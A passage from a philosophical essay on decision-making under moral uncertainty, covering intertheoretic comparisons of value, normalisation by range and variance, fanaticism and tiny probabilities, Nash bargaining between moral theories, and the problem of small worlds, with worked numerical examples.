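Riedener does not use a quantity of this kind. His theorem left Jane free to give a unit of value system 2 any positive value, and in separate work he argues that her own deliberation determines which value to use. She starts with her beliefs about what she should do given her doubts, then improves them using the norms that govern beliefs in general, including a norm against abandoning existing beliefs unnecessarily. Her improved beliefs determine how her theories compare.

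Suppose Jane has thought hard about the three-option case. She is confident that B is right at her present credences, and that she should switch to A only if her credence in value system 1 reached 0.8. At that point, A and B must tie. If a unit of value system 2 is worth *k* units of value system 1, then

0.8 = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 × *k*

so *k* is about 1.7. She can use the same number in choices about which she has no firm view, and revise it if the results there seem wrong.

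In 2006 Jacob Ross proposed inferring how moral theories compare from judgments about what to do when uncertain between them. Tarsney objects that this doesn't explain why a unit of value on one theory is worth a given number of units on another. Riedener can answer that a comparison is only the product of deliberation, so there is no deeper fact to explain. A more serious worry is that the deliberation may start from a bad judgment. Bernard, the slaveholder in Harman's example, might be quite confident that a 10 per cent doubt about whether he may beat slaves should not change what he does. If he builds his scale from that judgment, it will treat beating people as a minor wrong, and a norm against giving up existing beliefs would help to keep it that way.

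### Credences without theories

In 2020 Jennifer Rose Carr proposed that the agent leave theories out of her calculation. Instead of asking how good A is on each theory, Jane would ask how choiceworthy A really is and divide her credence among the possible answers. The expected value of A is then

Σ *cr*(*u*(A) = λ) × λ

where *u* is the true measure of choiceworthiness, whatever it may be, λ runs over the values it might give to A, and *cr* is Jane's credence in each. Someone who thinks a table may be one or two metres long does not have to convert between two kinds of length, and on Carr's view Jane has no more need to convert between two kinds of value.

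Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that the sum is unproblematic once all the hypotheses share a unit, but asks how an agent could justifiably reach such hypotheses. In his example, a man cannot decide whether to follow Peter Singer or W. D. Ross on eating fish. He finds a blog post in which Singer endorses one set of values for such choices and an old manuscript in which Ross endorses another. The man now has credences in two sets of numbers and need not think about theories, but he has no reason to suppose that Singer and Ross use the same unit.

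Aboodi thinks that Carr's method can work when the doubt comes from a person's own conflicting intuitions. Inti is at lunch and wants the fish. She is inclined to think that animal suffering hardly matters beside human concerns, but suspects this of being prejudice. She sets a neutral act at 0, keeps one unit in mind throughout, and scores her options on both assumptions:

| | Animal suffering is negligible | Animal suffering counts like human suffering |
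|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 |
| Avoid the fish | −1 | −1 |

If Inti gives the two assumptions equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5, so she should avoid it. The same is true whenever she gives the second assumption more than about 29 per cent credence.

Aboodi points out that the comparison would be just as good if Inti thought of the two columns as theories. It works because one person constructed both columns in one unit. Carr's proposal may therefore be usable only where openly comparing theories would have been justified anyway. This seems right, and the example is closer to Clara's case than Aboodi allows. He says the hypotheses need not agree, but Inti can keep her unit constant largely because she thinks missing a meal she craves is equally bad on both assumptions. Someone whose doubt comes from two experts she respects has no such judgment with which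 to fix her unit.

### Rescaling for equal say

Another approach is to choose a fair rate instead of looking for the true one. *Normalising* two theories means rescaling them so that some feature of their scores is equal. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst options in each choice equal on every theory. Tarsney notes that the rate between two theories then changes from one choice to the next, and an agent can knowingly end up with a course of action that is worse on all her theories than another she could have taken. Sepielli considered using the best and worst *conceivable* options instead, but most consequentialist theories have neither, because we can always imagine another happy or miserable person.

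Sepielli had earlier tried to match theories at points where they agree on the ratios between differences in value. Suppose three options score 0, 1 and 2 on both of two theories, while three others score 10, 20 and 30 on the first theory and 10, 11 and 12 on the second. Matching the theories on the first three options implies that their units are equal, but matching them on the other three implies that one unit on the second theory is worth ten on the first. MacAskill pointed out that such conflicts can arise, and Sepielli abandoned the method.

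MacAskill and colleagues equalise the variance, for theories that measure differences but share no unit. With *n* options and an average score of *m*, the variance of a theory's scores is

Var = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ (*CW*(*O*ⱼ) − *m*)²

To normalise, the agent divides each value system's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). In the three-option case, the standard deviation is 0.419 for value system 1. If Jane has multiplied value system 2's scores by ten, their standard deviation is 4.19, so the division cancels the factor of ten. The weighted totals are 1.43 for A, 1.67 for B and 0.95 for C, and B wins whatever units she started with.

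Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued in 2020 that equalising the variance of theories' scores is the best way to give them an equal say. A theory's range depends only on its highest and lowest scores, which can be unrepresentative. Suppose there are ten options. On one theory, five score 1 and five score 0, while on another, one scores 1 and nine score 0. The ranges are equal, but of the 45 possible pairs of options, 25 differ in score on the first theory and only 9 on the second. Under range normalisation, the first theory would therefore influence far more decisions. Equalising variance compensates by making the gap between the two scores about 1.7 times as large on the second theory as on the first.

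Their argument for variance in particular is geometrical. They treat a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, with one dimension for each option. A theory that rates every option equally would not affect any decision, so a theory's distance from complete indifference is a natural measure of its influence. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. They also show that other assumptions about equal influence lead to other measures of spread, so the argument is only as strong as the case for measuring distance this way.

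Giving theories equal say can be wrong when they have a common unit. Clara's pleasure-only theory favours the clinic over the museum by 6, and her broader theory favours the museum by 14. If she normalised over these two options, she would treat the gaps as equal and, with 0.4 credence that beauty matters, fund the clinic. But both theories value pleasure equally, so the larger gap reflects a real difference in how much is at stake. This is why MacAskill and colleagues normalise only when theories lack a common unit.

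The example also shows that in any choice between two options, normalisation makes the gap between them the same size on every theory. With two theories, the agent therefore follows the more probable one. The meat-eater with 40 per cent credence that eating meat is as bad as cannibalism would go on eating it. She can avoid this by normalising over a wide set of options instead of only the two she faces. Cannibalism is far worse than most acts on any theory that condemns it, so the possible wrong of eating meat would again count heavily. But then she has to decide which options to include and how much weight to give each, and for some theories the variance may be infinite.

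### An application that nobody would fund

Normalising over the options at hand has another fault, which the case of Abdullah's grants programme brings out. The migraine research that harms rats changed the result of bargaining there, and it does the same to normalised scores. With equal credence in his two views, Abdullah gets these averages after normalising, with and without the research:

| | Equal range, three applications | Equal range, all four | Equal variance, three applications | Equal variance, all four |
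|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 0.50 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| Vegan leaflets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Disease eradication | 0.70 | 0.91 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Migraine research | – | 0 | – | −0.88 |

With three applications, eradication ranks first by either method, but cash transfers rank first by both once the migraine research is added. The research scores −50 on the view that all sentient creatures count, which widens the range of scores on that view from 10 points to 70. Eradication's 5-point lead over cash transfers on that view therefore falls from half of the range to a fourteenth.

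The remedy Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used for the Nash solution also works here. If Abdullah first removes every option that is not Pareto optimal, the migraine research drops out and eradication wins again. But this removes only options that another option beats on both views. If the research helped human patients slightly more than cash transfers would, scoring 10.1 on the humans-only view, it would be Pareto optimal. Abdullah still wouldn't fund it, but including it would again make cash transfers win, under both equal range and equal variance.

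### Theories that only rank

All these methods need scores. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, comparing units is the easy problem, and the hard one is combining a theory that measures how much better one option is than another with a theory that only ranks them. Voting rules avoid the hard problem by using only each theory's ranking, which discards the measurements the first theory provides. Awarding points by rank gives the ranking-only theory measurements that it doesn't contain.

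The paper casts doubt on whether any credible theory is purely ordinal. A purely ordinal theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving it $4,999, and giving it $4,999 above bombing a school, but on that theory it would not be true that the second gap is larger than the first. That is absurd, so perhaps nobody should have any credence in such a theory. More plausible theories might have incomplete measurements, which the paper represents with a range of scores, just as Chile's latitude can be given as 17 to 56 degrees south.

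The wider the ranges, the less guidance the rule gives the agent. If value system 2 only ranked Jane's options, it would leave open whether C was barely or vastly better than A, and she would have no grounds for ruling out any of her three options. The rule would exclude only an option that some other option matched or beat on both value systems. The paper accepts this permissiveness for theories that really are ordinal, and suggests that people who find it excessive are probably dealing with theories that are not.

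### Scoring options by desire

Makins traces several of MEC's difficulties to how it assigns values to options. In his example, a lottery winner has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory on which giving the winnings to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving them to her family scores 10. She has 0.6 credence in a theory on which the charity scores 40 and her family scores 60. The expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for her family.

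MEC faces three difficulties. First, the scores come from different theories, so they may not be comparable. Second, a code such as the Ten Commandments doesn't come with scores, so a person with some credence in it can't apply MEC at all. Third, MEC is subject to *swamping*, where a theory whose scores differ enough between options decides the matter, however improbable the theory is. MEC would favor the charity even if the winner's credence in the impartial theory were only 0.02.

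Makins proposes that the agent ask how much she would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the option has on that theory. Her answer may balance morality and her own interests. If the impartial theory were true, the lottery winner might want to help the charity to degree 10 and her family to degree 4. If the other theory were true, she might want to help the charity to degree 2 and her family to degree 9. The expected strength of her desire is then 5.2 for helping the charity and 7.0 for helping her family, so she gives the money to her family.

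This would help with all three difficulties. A believer can want very much not to break a commandment even though the commandment has no number attached. Because the desires all belong to one person, it is more plausible that their strengths share a unit than that the values of rival theories do. The strength of a desire also need not grow in proportion to the stakes on a theory, so a remote possibility of enormous value may influence the person only modestly.

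But Makins is concerned with what it is rational for someone to do given her ends, whereas Jane wanted to know what she should do given her moral doubts. If the lottery winner would care little about strangers even supposing she owed them everything, her best choice under the proposal is to ignore them. That may fairly describe what is rational for her, but people who worry about moral risk usually want advice that doesn't depend on how much they already care.

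Choices alone also cannot fix the unit. Suppose Jane's choices fit equally strong desires under two theories, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The same choices fit equal credences if her desires are 1.5 times as strong under the first theory. Critch's state-dependent values had a similar problem, because choices alone could not reveal the probabilities behind them. Jane can also consult her feelings, but a sceptic will doubt that feelings about imagined moral worlds are precise enough to set a scale.

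### Comparing people

The grants officer's problem seems to have the same formal structure. A client's utilities also have an arbitrary zero and unit, and many decision theorists regard comparisons between two people's utilities as meaningless. If the second client says he feels ten times as strongly as the first, the clients' rankings of gambles cannot confirm or refute his claim.

The officer does have evidence that Jane lacks. Her clients are all human, with similar bodies and emotions, whereas moral theories have no common biology. She can also see what each client has given up for a cause and how each reacts to disappointment. Harsanyi thought that when two people are alike in every observable way, there is no good reason to suppose that one feels more than the other. This makes rough comparisons between people reasonable, though it won't yield a precise figure such as 1.7.

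Normalisation is also easier to justify between clients than between theories, since people can be entitled to an equal say even if their stakes are unequal. But people can misreport their scores. If the first client claims that B is worth only 0.1 to her when it is worth 0.7, an officer who normalises by range or by variance will choose A, that client's favourite. Jane doesn't face this problem with her theories. Unlike theories, clients can also agree on a scale and write it into the contract.

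### If there is no common scale

Susan's and Clara's cases refute the view that theories can never be compared. The remaining dispute is about theories that differ greatly. Tarsney imagines someone evenly divided between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push an innocent person in front of a trolley. The push would kill her, save another person's life and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. Most people would think that the killing is more wrong according to Kantianism than preventing the damage is good according to utilitarianism. If they are right, some comparison is possible even between these two theories.

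A sceptic could reply that people react this way because they find the ban on killing more plausible, not because they have compared two amounts. One could test this by asking people for judgments at many credences and in many kinds of choice. Suppose the credence at which Jane changes her choice in one case implies that a unit of value system 2 is worth about 1.7 units of value system 1. If she is using a common scale, her answers in other cases should imply roughly the same ratio. Finding this would be some evidence of such a scale, while a ratio of 1.7 for charities and 40 for careers would support the sceptic's explanation.

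Most of the rules would survive the sceptic's victory:

| Rule | What it needs | Three-option case |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, or obeying one principal | Weights and one ranking | A |
| Borda rule or pairwise contests | Weights and all the rankings | A |
| Newberry and Ord's parliament | Each theory's own scores | B |
| Nash solution, from the anti-utopia point | Each theory's own scores | B |
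| MEC after normalising | Each theory's own scores and a set of options | B |
| MEC, or a weighted sum of the principals' utilities | A common unit | A, B or C, depending on the unit |

If value systems cannot be measured on one scale, the Nash solution can still be used because it is scale invariant. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can be used only in its normalised form, and its totals then reflect a decision to treat the theories equally instead of a judgment about how much is at stake.

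The loss would be greatest in single choices between two options, such as the meat-eater's. To account for how serious the wrong might be, she would have to normalise over a wider set of options or bargain over many choices at once. Either way, she would be measuring the wrong against other wrongs under the same theory, and could not say that it was large compared with the pleasure of a nicer dinner.

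## How much a weakly held view with high stakes should count

Given a common unit, the meat-eater can say that the possible wrong is large compared with the pleasure of a nicer dinner. Under MEC, though, large enough stakes can make up for almost any lack of credence. Suppose Jane's credences in the three-option case are 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, and that a unit of value system 2 is worth *k* units of value system 1. The expected scores are then:

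- 0.99 for A
- 0.693 + 0.007 × *k* for B
- 0.01 × *k* for C

Jane should choose A if *k* is below about 42 and B if it is between 42 and 231. If *k* is above 231, she should choose C, even though she is 99 per cent sure that C is the worst of the three. Philosophers call a rule *fanatical* if it lets a very improbable theory determine a choice because the stakes would be enormous if that theory were true.

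### Insects and souls

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is sympathetic to the view that suffering matters equally in any species. She is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but she has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. She therefore spends nearly all her time and money on relieving insect suffering, though she thinks the project is almost certainly worthless.

There are over a billion insects for each human. If an insect's suffering would count as much as a human's, and Heiyau could help the same fraction of either group, MEC would favour the insects at any credence above about one in a billion. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put the ratio at a hundred billion or more, which is too high for 10¹⁹ insects, but the argument works with either figure.)

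In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Lives or Souls, a donor can either save a child's life through a malaria charity or give to the Against Hell Foundation, which reliably converts people to a religion that promises to save them from eternal damnation. She has almost no faith in the religion, but accepts that if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If her credence in it is one in a million, MEC favours the conversions if saving a soul would be worth more than saving a million lives.

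If damnation is infinitely bad, any positive credence is enough. But the donor may also have some credence in a rival religion that damns the converts. The expected score of funding conversions then combines an infinite gain with an infinite loss and is undefined. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) points out that many agents will have such opposing credences about every option, so MEC could not rank any of them. The donor could instead choose the option with the highest chance of an infinite gain minus its chance of an infinite loss, but she would then ignore every finite consideration, including the child.

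### Two senses of "stakes"

So far, high stakes have meant a large difference on one theory compared with a difference on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish this from a second sense, in which a choice has high stakes on a theory if it matters much more than a typical choice does on that same theory. Some invented numbers show how the two can come apart:

| | Gap between options in a typical choice | Gap in this choice | Ratio |
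|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense theory | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Religious theory | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

If the units are comparable, this choice matters 200,000 times as much on the religious theory as on the common-sense theory. In the second sense, the stakes are higher on the common-sense theory, because the choice is ten times as important as usual there and only twice as important as usual on the religious theory. The second sense needs no common scale, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by a constant changes the importance of this choice and of a usual one by the same factor. A theory therefore gains no extra influence if every choice is momentous on it.

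Bargaining can respond to stakes in this sense, since representatives trade minor issues for major ones. But this does not resolve Lives or Souls, because if few of the donor's choices affect anyone's soul, this one is exceptionally important by the religion's own standards too.

### Why someone might accept fanaticism

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the problem also arises under factual doubt, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral doubt. The factual version is just as stark. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the gamble, however small the chance, if the possible outcome is good enough. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats such verdicts as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory.

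Heiyau's case supports the reply because she mainly doubts whether insects feel anything, which is at least partly a factual question. Even someone who thinks moral credences are irrelevant has to decide how much a tiny chance of insect suffering should count.

Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 693 trades, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years if it worked, but the chance of that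 is less than one in 10²¹.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*: however good a certain payoff is, an arbitrarily tiny chance of some larger finite payoff is better.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

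Timidity has strange consequences, though it may sound like common sense. One timid view is that the value of happy lives has an upper limit. How much another life adds may then depend on how many happy lives there have already been, so events in remote places and times that nobody can now affect could change what someone ought to do today. Recklessness also has problems, because it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and it implies that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than every guaranteed finite one.

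The trilemma weakens the objection to MEC, because a critic who finds fanaticism absurd has to accept something else that looks absurd. It does not show that recklessness is the best of the three options.

### Baker's case against MEC

Baker argues that MEC cannot simply borrow a solution from the theory of factual risk, such as putting an upper limit on value. A person may be able to adopt a limit for her own preferences, but a morally uncertain agent cannot impose one on the moral theories she is considering. Under total utilitarianism, each additional happy person adds as much value as the last, however many there already are. If the agent has any credence in a theory without a limit, its stakes can grow until they outweigh everything else.

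A more promising idea is to limit how much the agent responds to the theories' scores. Baker illustrates it with a choice between two options:

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected score | Expected score after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | 10.00 | 9.97 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15.00 | 5.00 |

Under MEC the agent should take the second option. But if she first replaces each score *x* with 100 × tanh(*x*/100), a function that barely changes small scores and never exceeds 100, the million becomes 100 and she should take the first option instead.

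The cap can also hide differences that ought to matter. Suppose one option scores 100,000 on a theory with 0.49 credence and 0 on its rival, which has 0.51 credence. Another option scores 0 on the first theory and 10,000 on the rival. After capping, both large scores are about 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49. This seems wrong, because the credences are almost equal and the stakes differ by a factor of ten.

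The agent may also doubt whether she should use a cap at all. If she gives some credence to plain MEC and weighs the two rules using the scores each gives the options, the fanatical theory can dominate her choice again, because the second option's advantage under plain MEC grows without limit as that theory's stakes rise. She could refuse to weigh the rules against each other, but Baker thinks a defender of the cap would have to justify refusing.

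Another solution is to ignore possibilities that one knows to be false. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to produce an astronomical amount of good in return for a person's wallet. The person plausibly knows that he is lying, even if her credence in his promise is slightly above zero. Baker doubts that she also knows that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false. Some philosophers defend absolute prohibitions on murder, for example, and others argue that the interests of countless future people should govern many present choices.

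MacAskill and colleagues' universal scale makes this problem worse. Every moral theory on such a scale has *amplifications*, which give the same rankings for the same reasons but multiply all the differences in choiceworthiness. Suppose Jane considers versions of value system 2 that multiply its scores by 2, 4, 8 and so on. If her credence halves at each step, every version adds the same amount to option C's expected score, and the total has no limit. If her credence falls to a quarter at each step, each version adds half as much as the one before, and the total is finite. The versions differ only in scale, so it is hard to see what would justify one pattern of credences over the other.

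Riedener's account avoids this difficulty because Jane sets the scale from her own judgments about what to do. She would not give value system 2 enormous stakes unless she already thought that a tiny credence in it should sway her. But Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, endorse Brian Hedden's objection that Jane wanted a rule to take her from her credences to a decision, and this rule requires her to have views about the decision first.

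Normalising the theories would remove the enormous stakes, but Baker objects that this would make MEC insensitive to real differences in stakes. He concludes that MEC is significantly less plausible than rivals that are not fanatical. His arguments show that MEC's defenders need their own solution to fanaticism. How much this favours a rival depends on whether it avoids fanaticism without ignoring serious risks.

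### How far bargaining escapes

A theory cannot gain influence under the Nash solution merely by having stakes a million times larger, because the solution is scale invariant. In the marketplace, each theory receives resources in proportion to its credence, so a religion with one-in-a-million credence would control less than half a cent of a $4,000 donation.

This protection also removes some caution that people may want. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone almost certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because she still has a small credence that killing is gravely wrong. Under MEC she can refuse if the possible wrong is large enough. If killing and refusing are her only options, the Nash solution from the anti-utopia point is a lottery weighted by her credences, as it was for the meat-eater. She would therefore almost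 always have to kill.

Nor is the Nash solution completely immune to fanaticism. Let *O*₁ be the option that the probable theory favours and *O*₂ the one that only the improbable theory favours. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, if these are the only options apart from lotteries between them, the solution selects *O*₂ outright when

*p*₂ / *p*₁ > [(*u*₁(*O*₁) − *u*₁(*O*₂)) / (*u*₁(*O*₂) − *u*₁(*d*))] × [(*u*₂(*O*₂) − *u*₂(*d*)) / (*u*₂(*O*₂) − *u*₂(*O*₁))]

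where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the credences in the two theories, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the theories' scores, and *d* is the disagreement point. The first fraction is small when failure to agree would be so bad on the probable theory that *O*₂ is still far better. The second is close to 1 when failure to agree is only about as bad as *O*₁ on the improbable theory. In that situation, the probable theory's representative will accept almost anything to get a deal, and the other representative can hold out.

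Suppose Heiyau has to sign one of two funding packages tonight. Both pay to repair a dam that will otherwise burst and flood a town. One package gives the rest of the money to a hospital, and the other spends it on insects. She has 0.99 credence in a theory on which the hospital package scores 1, the insect package 0 and signing neither −200. On her other theory, the insect package scores 1 and the other two outcomes score 0, because the drowned town is negligible beside the suffering of insects. The ratio of her credences is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, which exceeds the right-hand side, 1/200 × 1/1 = 0.005, so she should sign the insect package.

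With a less terrible flood, the representatives would agree on a lottery:

| Score for signing neither, on the probable theory | Chance of the hospital package | Chance of the insect package |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| −50 | 49% | 51% |
| −99 or lower | 0% | 100% |

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining resists fanaticism because every representative must find the outcome acceptable. In this case, every representative accepts the outcome only because the alternative is a flood. The danger to the town isn't evidence that insects suffer, so it should not strengthen the case for funding insect welfare.

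Heiyau could avoid the result by using the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point. With only these two packages, each theory's worst score is 0 and the insect package has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen. But a third package might leave the dam unrepaired and spend the savings on insects, scoring −200 on the probable theory and 1.01 on the improbable one. It would be Pareto optimal, because no other package scores as high on the improbable theory. Including it would lower the worst score on the probable theory to −200, and the original insect package would win outright again. Whether real cases meet the condition therefore depends on which disagreement point the agent chooses and which options she lists.

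### Slight credence in a demanding theory

An improbable theory can settle a choice without enormous stakes if the agent's other theories rank the options equally. In the case Kaczmarek and colleagues call Nets or Wheels, George can buy a car or donate to save a child's life. If the two options are equally choiceworthy on his common-sense theory, donating is at least as good on every theory he considers and better on Singer's. This *dominance argument* applies at any positive credence in Singer's view, even one in a billion.

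MacAskill and colleagues would again count the agent's own interests, so George could buy the car if his credence in Singer's view were low. Leora Sung objects that this replaces one demand with another, because George would sometimes be forbidden to sacrifice his interests. His common-sense theory permits either choice, whereas MEC would do so only if the expected scores tied.

The marketplace lets George keep most of his money, but only by giving up respect for unanimity if the common-sense theory really is indifferent.

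A better answer, from Kaczmarek and Lloyd, is that the common-sense theory is not indifferent. They distinguish two strengths a reason can have. Its *requiring strength* is how far it counts towards making an option obligatory, and its *justifying strength* is how far it counts towards making the option permissible. An option is permissible if the justifying strength of the reasons for it is at least as great as the requiring strength of the reasons for any alternative.

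In their main example, someone can stop a trolley from killing five strangers only by putting his legs in its path. On a theory from Daniel Muñoz, his right over his own body justifies keeping his legs without requiring him to. On Singer's view the two strengths never differ. With equal credence in the two theories, the numbers are:

| | Muñoz: requiring / justifying | Singer: requiring / justifying | Expected: requiring / justifying |
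|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 / 10 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 5.25 |
| Rescue | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

Kaczmarek and Lloyd apply the test for permissibility to the expected strengths. Rescuing passes. Refusing also passes, because 5.25 is greater than 5. If eight people were on the track, the requiring strength of the reasons for rescue would rise to 8 and he would have to save them. With five people, he may refuse as long as his credence in Muñoz's theory is at least about 47 per cent.

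The same reasoning applies to George. If his common-sense theory strongly justifies spending his savings on himself, a slight credence in Singer's view doesn't oblige him to donate. Donating is still better in one sense, because the reasons that can require an action favour it. This explains why George is free to spend the money without denying that unanimity matters. It rejects the dominance argument's assumption that a single number can describe how each theory rates the car.

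The rule still needs a common unit, and Kaczmarek and Lloyd accept that it is still fanatical. Suppose the man with the trolley has 99 per cent credence in Muñoz's theory and 1 per cent in a theory on which the reasons for saving the five have a requiring strength of 1,000. The expected requiring strength for rescue is then 14.95, which exceeds the expected justifying strength of about 9.9 for refusing, so he must give up his legs. An improbable theory can also make an option permissible too easily. In one of their examples, an agent is certain that there are strong reasons against an option and 99.9 per cent sure that nothing justifies it. The option still counts as acceptable because it has enormous justifying strength on a theory in which she has 0.1 per cent credence.

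### Clients who care more

Suppose one of the grants officer's clients has 99 per cent of the influence and the other has 1 per cent, and the second client says that the soup kitchens matter to him 300 times as much as the pills matter to the first. If she believes him and adds up weighted utilities, she should choose C, by the same arithmetic that applied to Jane. Under the Nash solution, his claim would make no difference.

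Heiyau is pursuing a benefit that almost certainly does not exist. The officer who chooses C is responding to feelings the second client really has, so it would be odd to call her fanatical. His 1 per cent is his share of influence, not the probability that he has those feelings. If the officer's job is to do as much as she can for her clients, strong feelings are a reason to give him more. If the shares reflect what each client paid in, they were presumably meant to limit his influence however strongly he felt, and she should keep to them.

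Bargaining power is a poor measure of how much people care. If failing to agree would ruin the first client but hardly affect the second, the second could get his way even with only 1 per cent of the weight.

It is easier for the officer to find out which grants matter most to each client than to find out which client cares more about a given grant. Suppose she has 100 grants to award. She gives the first client 99 points and the second 1 point to bid with, and the higher bidder decides who gets each grant. If the first client cares equally about every grant and spreads the points evenly, each grant gets a bid of 0.99. The second client can put his whole point on the grant he cares about most and win it. His bid shows that this grant matters more to him than any of the other 99, but not that he cares about it more than the first client does. To judge that, the officer has only rough evidence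 from how the two clients behave and what they give up.

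## Whether the rules stay consistent across several choices

The bidding scheme works only because the officer awards all 100 grants together. If she held a separate auction for each grant, with fresh points every time, the first client would outbid the second by 99 to 1 and win them all. Several rules for moral uncertainty also give different results depending on how an agent groups her choices. Some can lead her to make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory she takes seriously, than another series she could have made.

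### One choice or two

In Two Binary Choices, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reuse the scores from Greaves's case against majority voting in the moral parliament. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reduce extinction risk or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Each cell lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

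| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian theory, 19 points depend on where the money goes and only 1 on whether Jenny kills. On the common-sense theory it is the other way round.

Suppose the theories' representatives bargain over all four combinations at once. Gains are measured from the worst Pareto optimal score, which is −10 on each theory. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk gains 19 on both theories, while killing one and supporting homeless people gains 1 on both. Each of the other combinations gains 20 on one theory and nothing on the other, so its Nash product is zero. The representatives therefore agree on letting two die and reducing extinction risk, and Jenny scores 9 on both theories.

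If she makes the choices one at a time, the theories disagree each time about which of the two options is better. The Nash solution, measured from the anti-utopia point, is then a lottery weighted by her credences, so she tosses one fair coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide what to do with the money. As in the meat-eater's case, the size of the gaps between the options' scores does not affect the odds. Her expected score is 0 on both theories instead of 9. She also has a one-in-four chance of both killing someone and supporting homeless people, which scores −9 on both theories.

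Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*, after a similar problem Leonard Savage discussed in decision theory. A small world is a model of one decision that leaves out the agent's other decisions. Everyone has to use such models, and there is no single correct way to divide a life into them, so a rule whose advice depends on the division is arbitrary.

MEC avoids the problem here. If the two theories' units are comparable, killing changes the expected score by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 19 = −9, so Jenny lets the two die. Giving to reduce extinction risk instead of to help homeless people changes it by 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9, so she gives to reduce extinction risk. This is the same combination she would have chosen by comparing all four combinations at once.

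This works because the issues are separable, which means that on each theory the score of a combination is the sum of a score for the killing and a score for the gift. The expected score is then also a sum, so Jenny maximises it by maximising each part. The scores would not add up if, on one theory, killing someone meant that she owed the money to the victim's family. She would then have to consider the choices together under any rule.

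MEC also needs the same exchange rate between the theories in both choices. As Kaczmarek and colleagues note, the normalised form of MEC has a small-worlds problem too. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each choice, the gaps of 1 and 19 become equal. Both choices then end in ties, so she may pick any of the four combinations. If she had 51 per cent credence in utilitarianism, she would kill one person and fund extinction-risk reduction, a combination that scores −10 on the common-sense theory.

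In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raised the problem of small worlds as an objection to bargaining: its recommendation can change depending on how broadly a choice is framed. Rescaled MEC has the same problem unless Jenny rescales the theories once, over a wide set of options, and uses that scale for all her choices.

### Plans that an agent can decide on

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the choice of a small world need not be arbitrary. They argue that people turn to a theory of moral uncertainty when they are deciding what to do, so an agent's options are the plans that she can decide on now. They call this view *decisionism* and base it on work by Brian Hedden. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over all four. Hardly anyone can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so decisionism rules out a model of an agent's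 whole life. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something.

The reply gives the right answer for Jenny, but an agent that could plan decades ahead is a harder case. Suppose the gift is not due for thirty years. If an ordinary person cannot settle it today, she must bargain over the killing alone, and she tosses a coin. The far-sighted planner can settle both choices and should let the two die. The planner and the ordinary person have the same credences and face the same choice today, yet only the ordinary person risks having to kill. Kaczmarek and colleagues could say that what people should do often depends on their abilities, and that only the planner can offer the utilitarian representative anything in return for giving way. Still, being unable to plan that far ahead seems a strange reason to toss a coin over someone's life.

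Planning far ahead helps only an agent that can also commit to its plan. Once the planner has let the two die, only the choice about the gift remains. If it bargains again at that point, it tosses a coin between an outcome that scores 9 for both representatives and one that scores −10 for the utilitarian and 10 for the other. The utilitarian, who gave way on the killing in return for the gift, now expects −0.5 instead of 9. If she had foreseen this, she would not have given way, and the planner would be back to tossing two coins.

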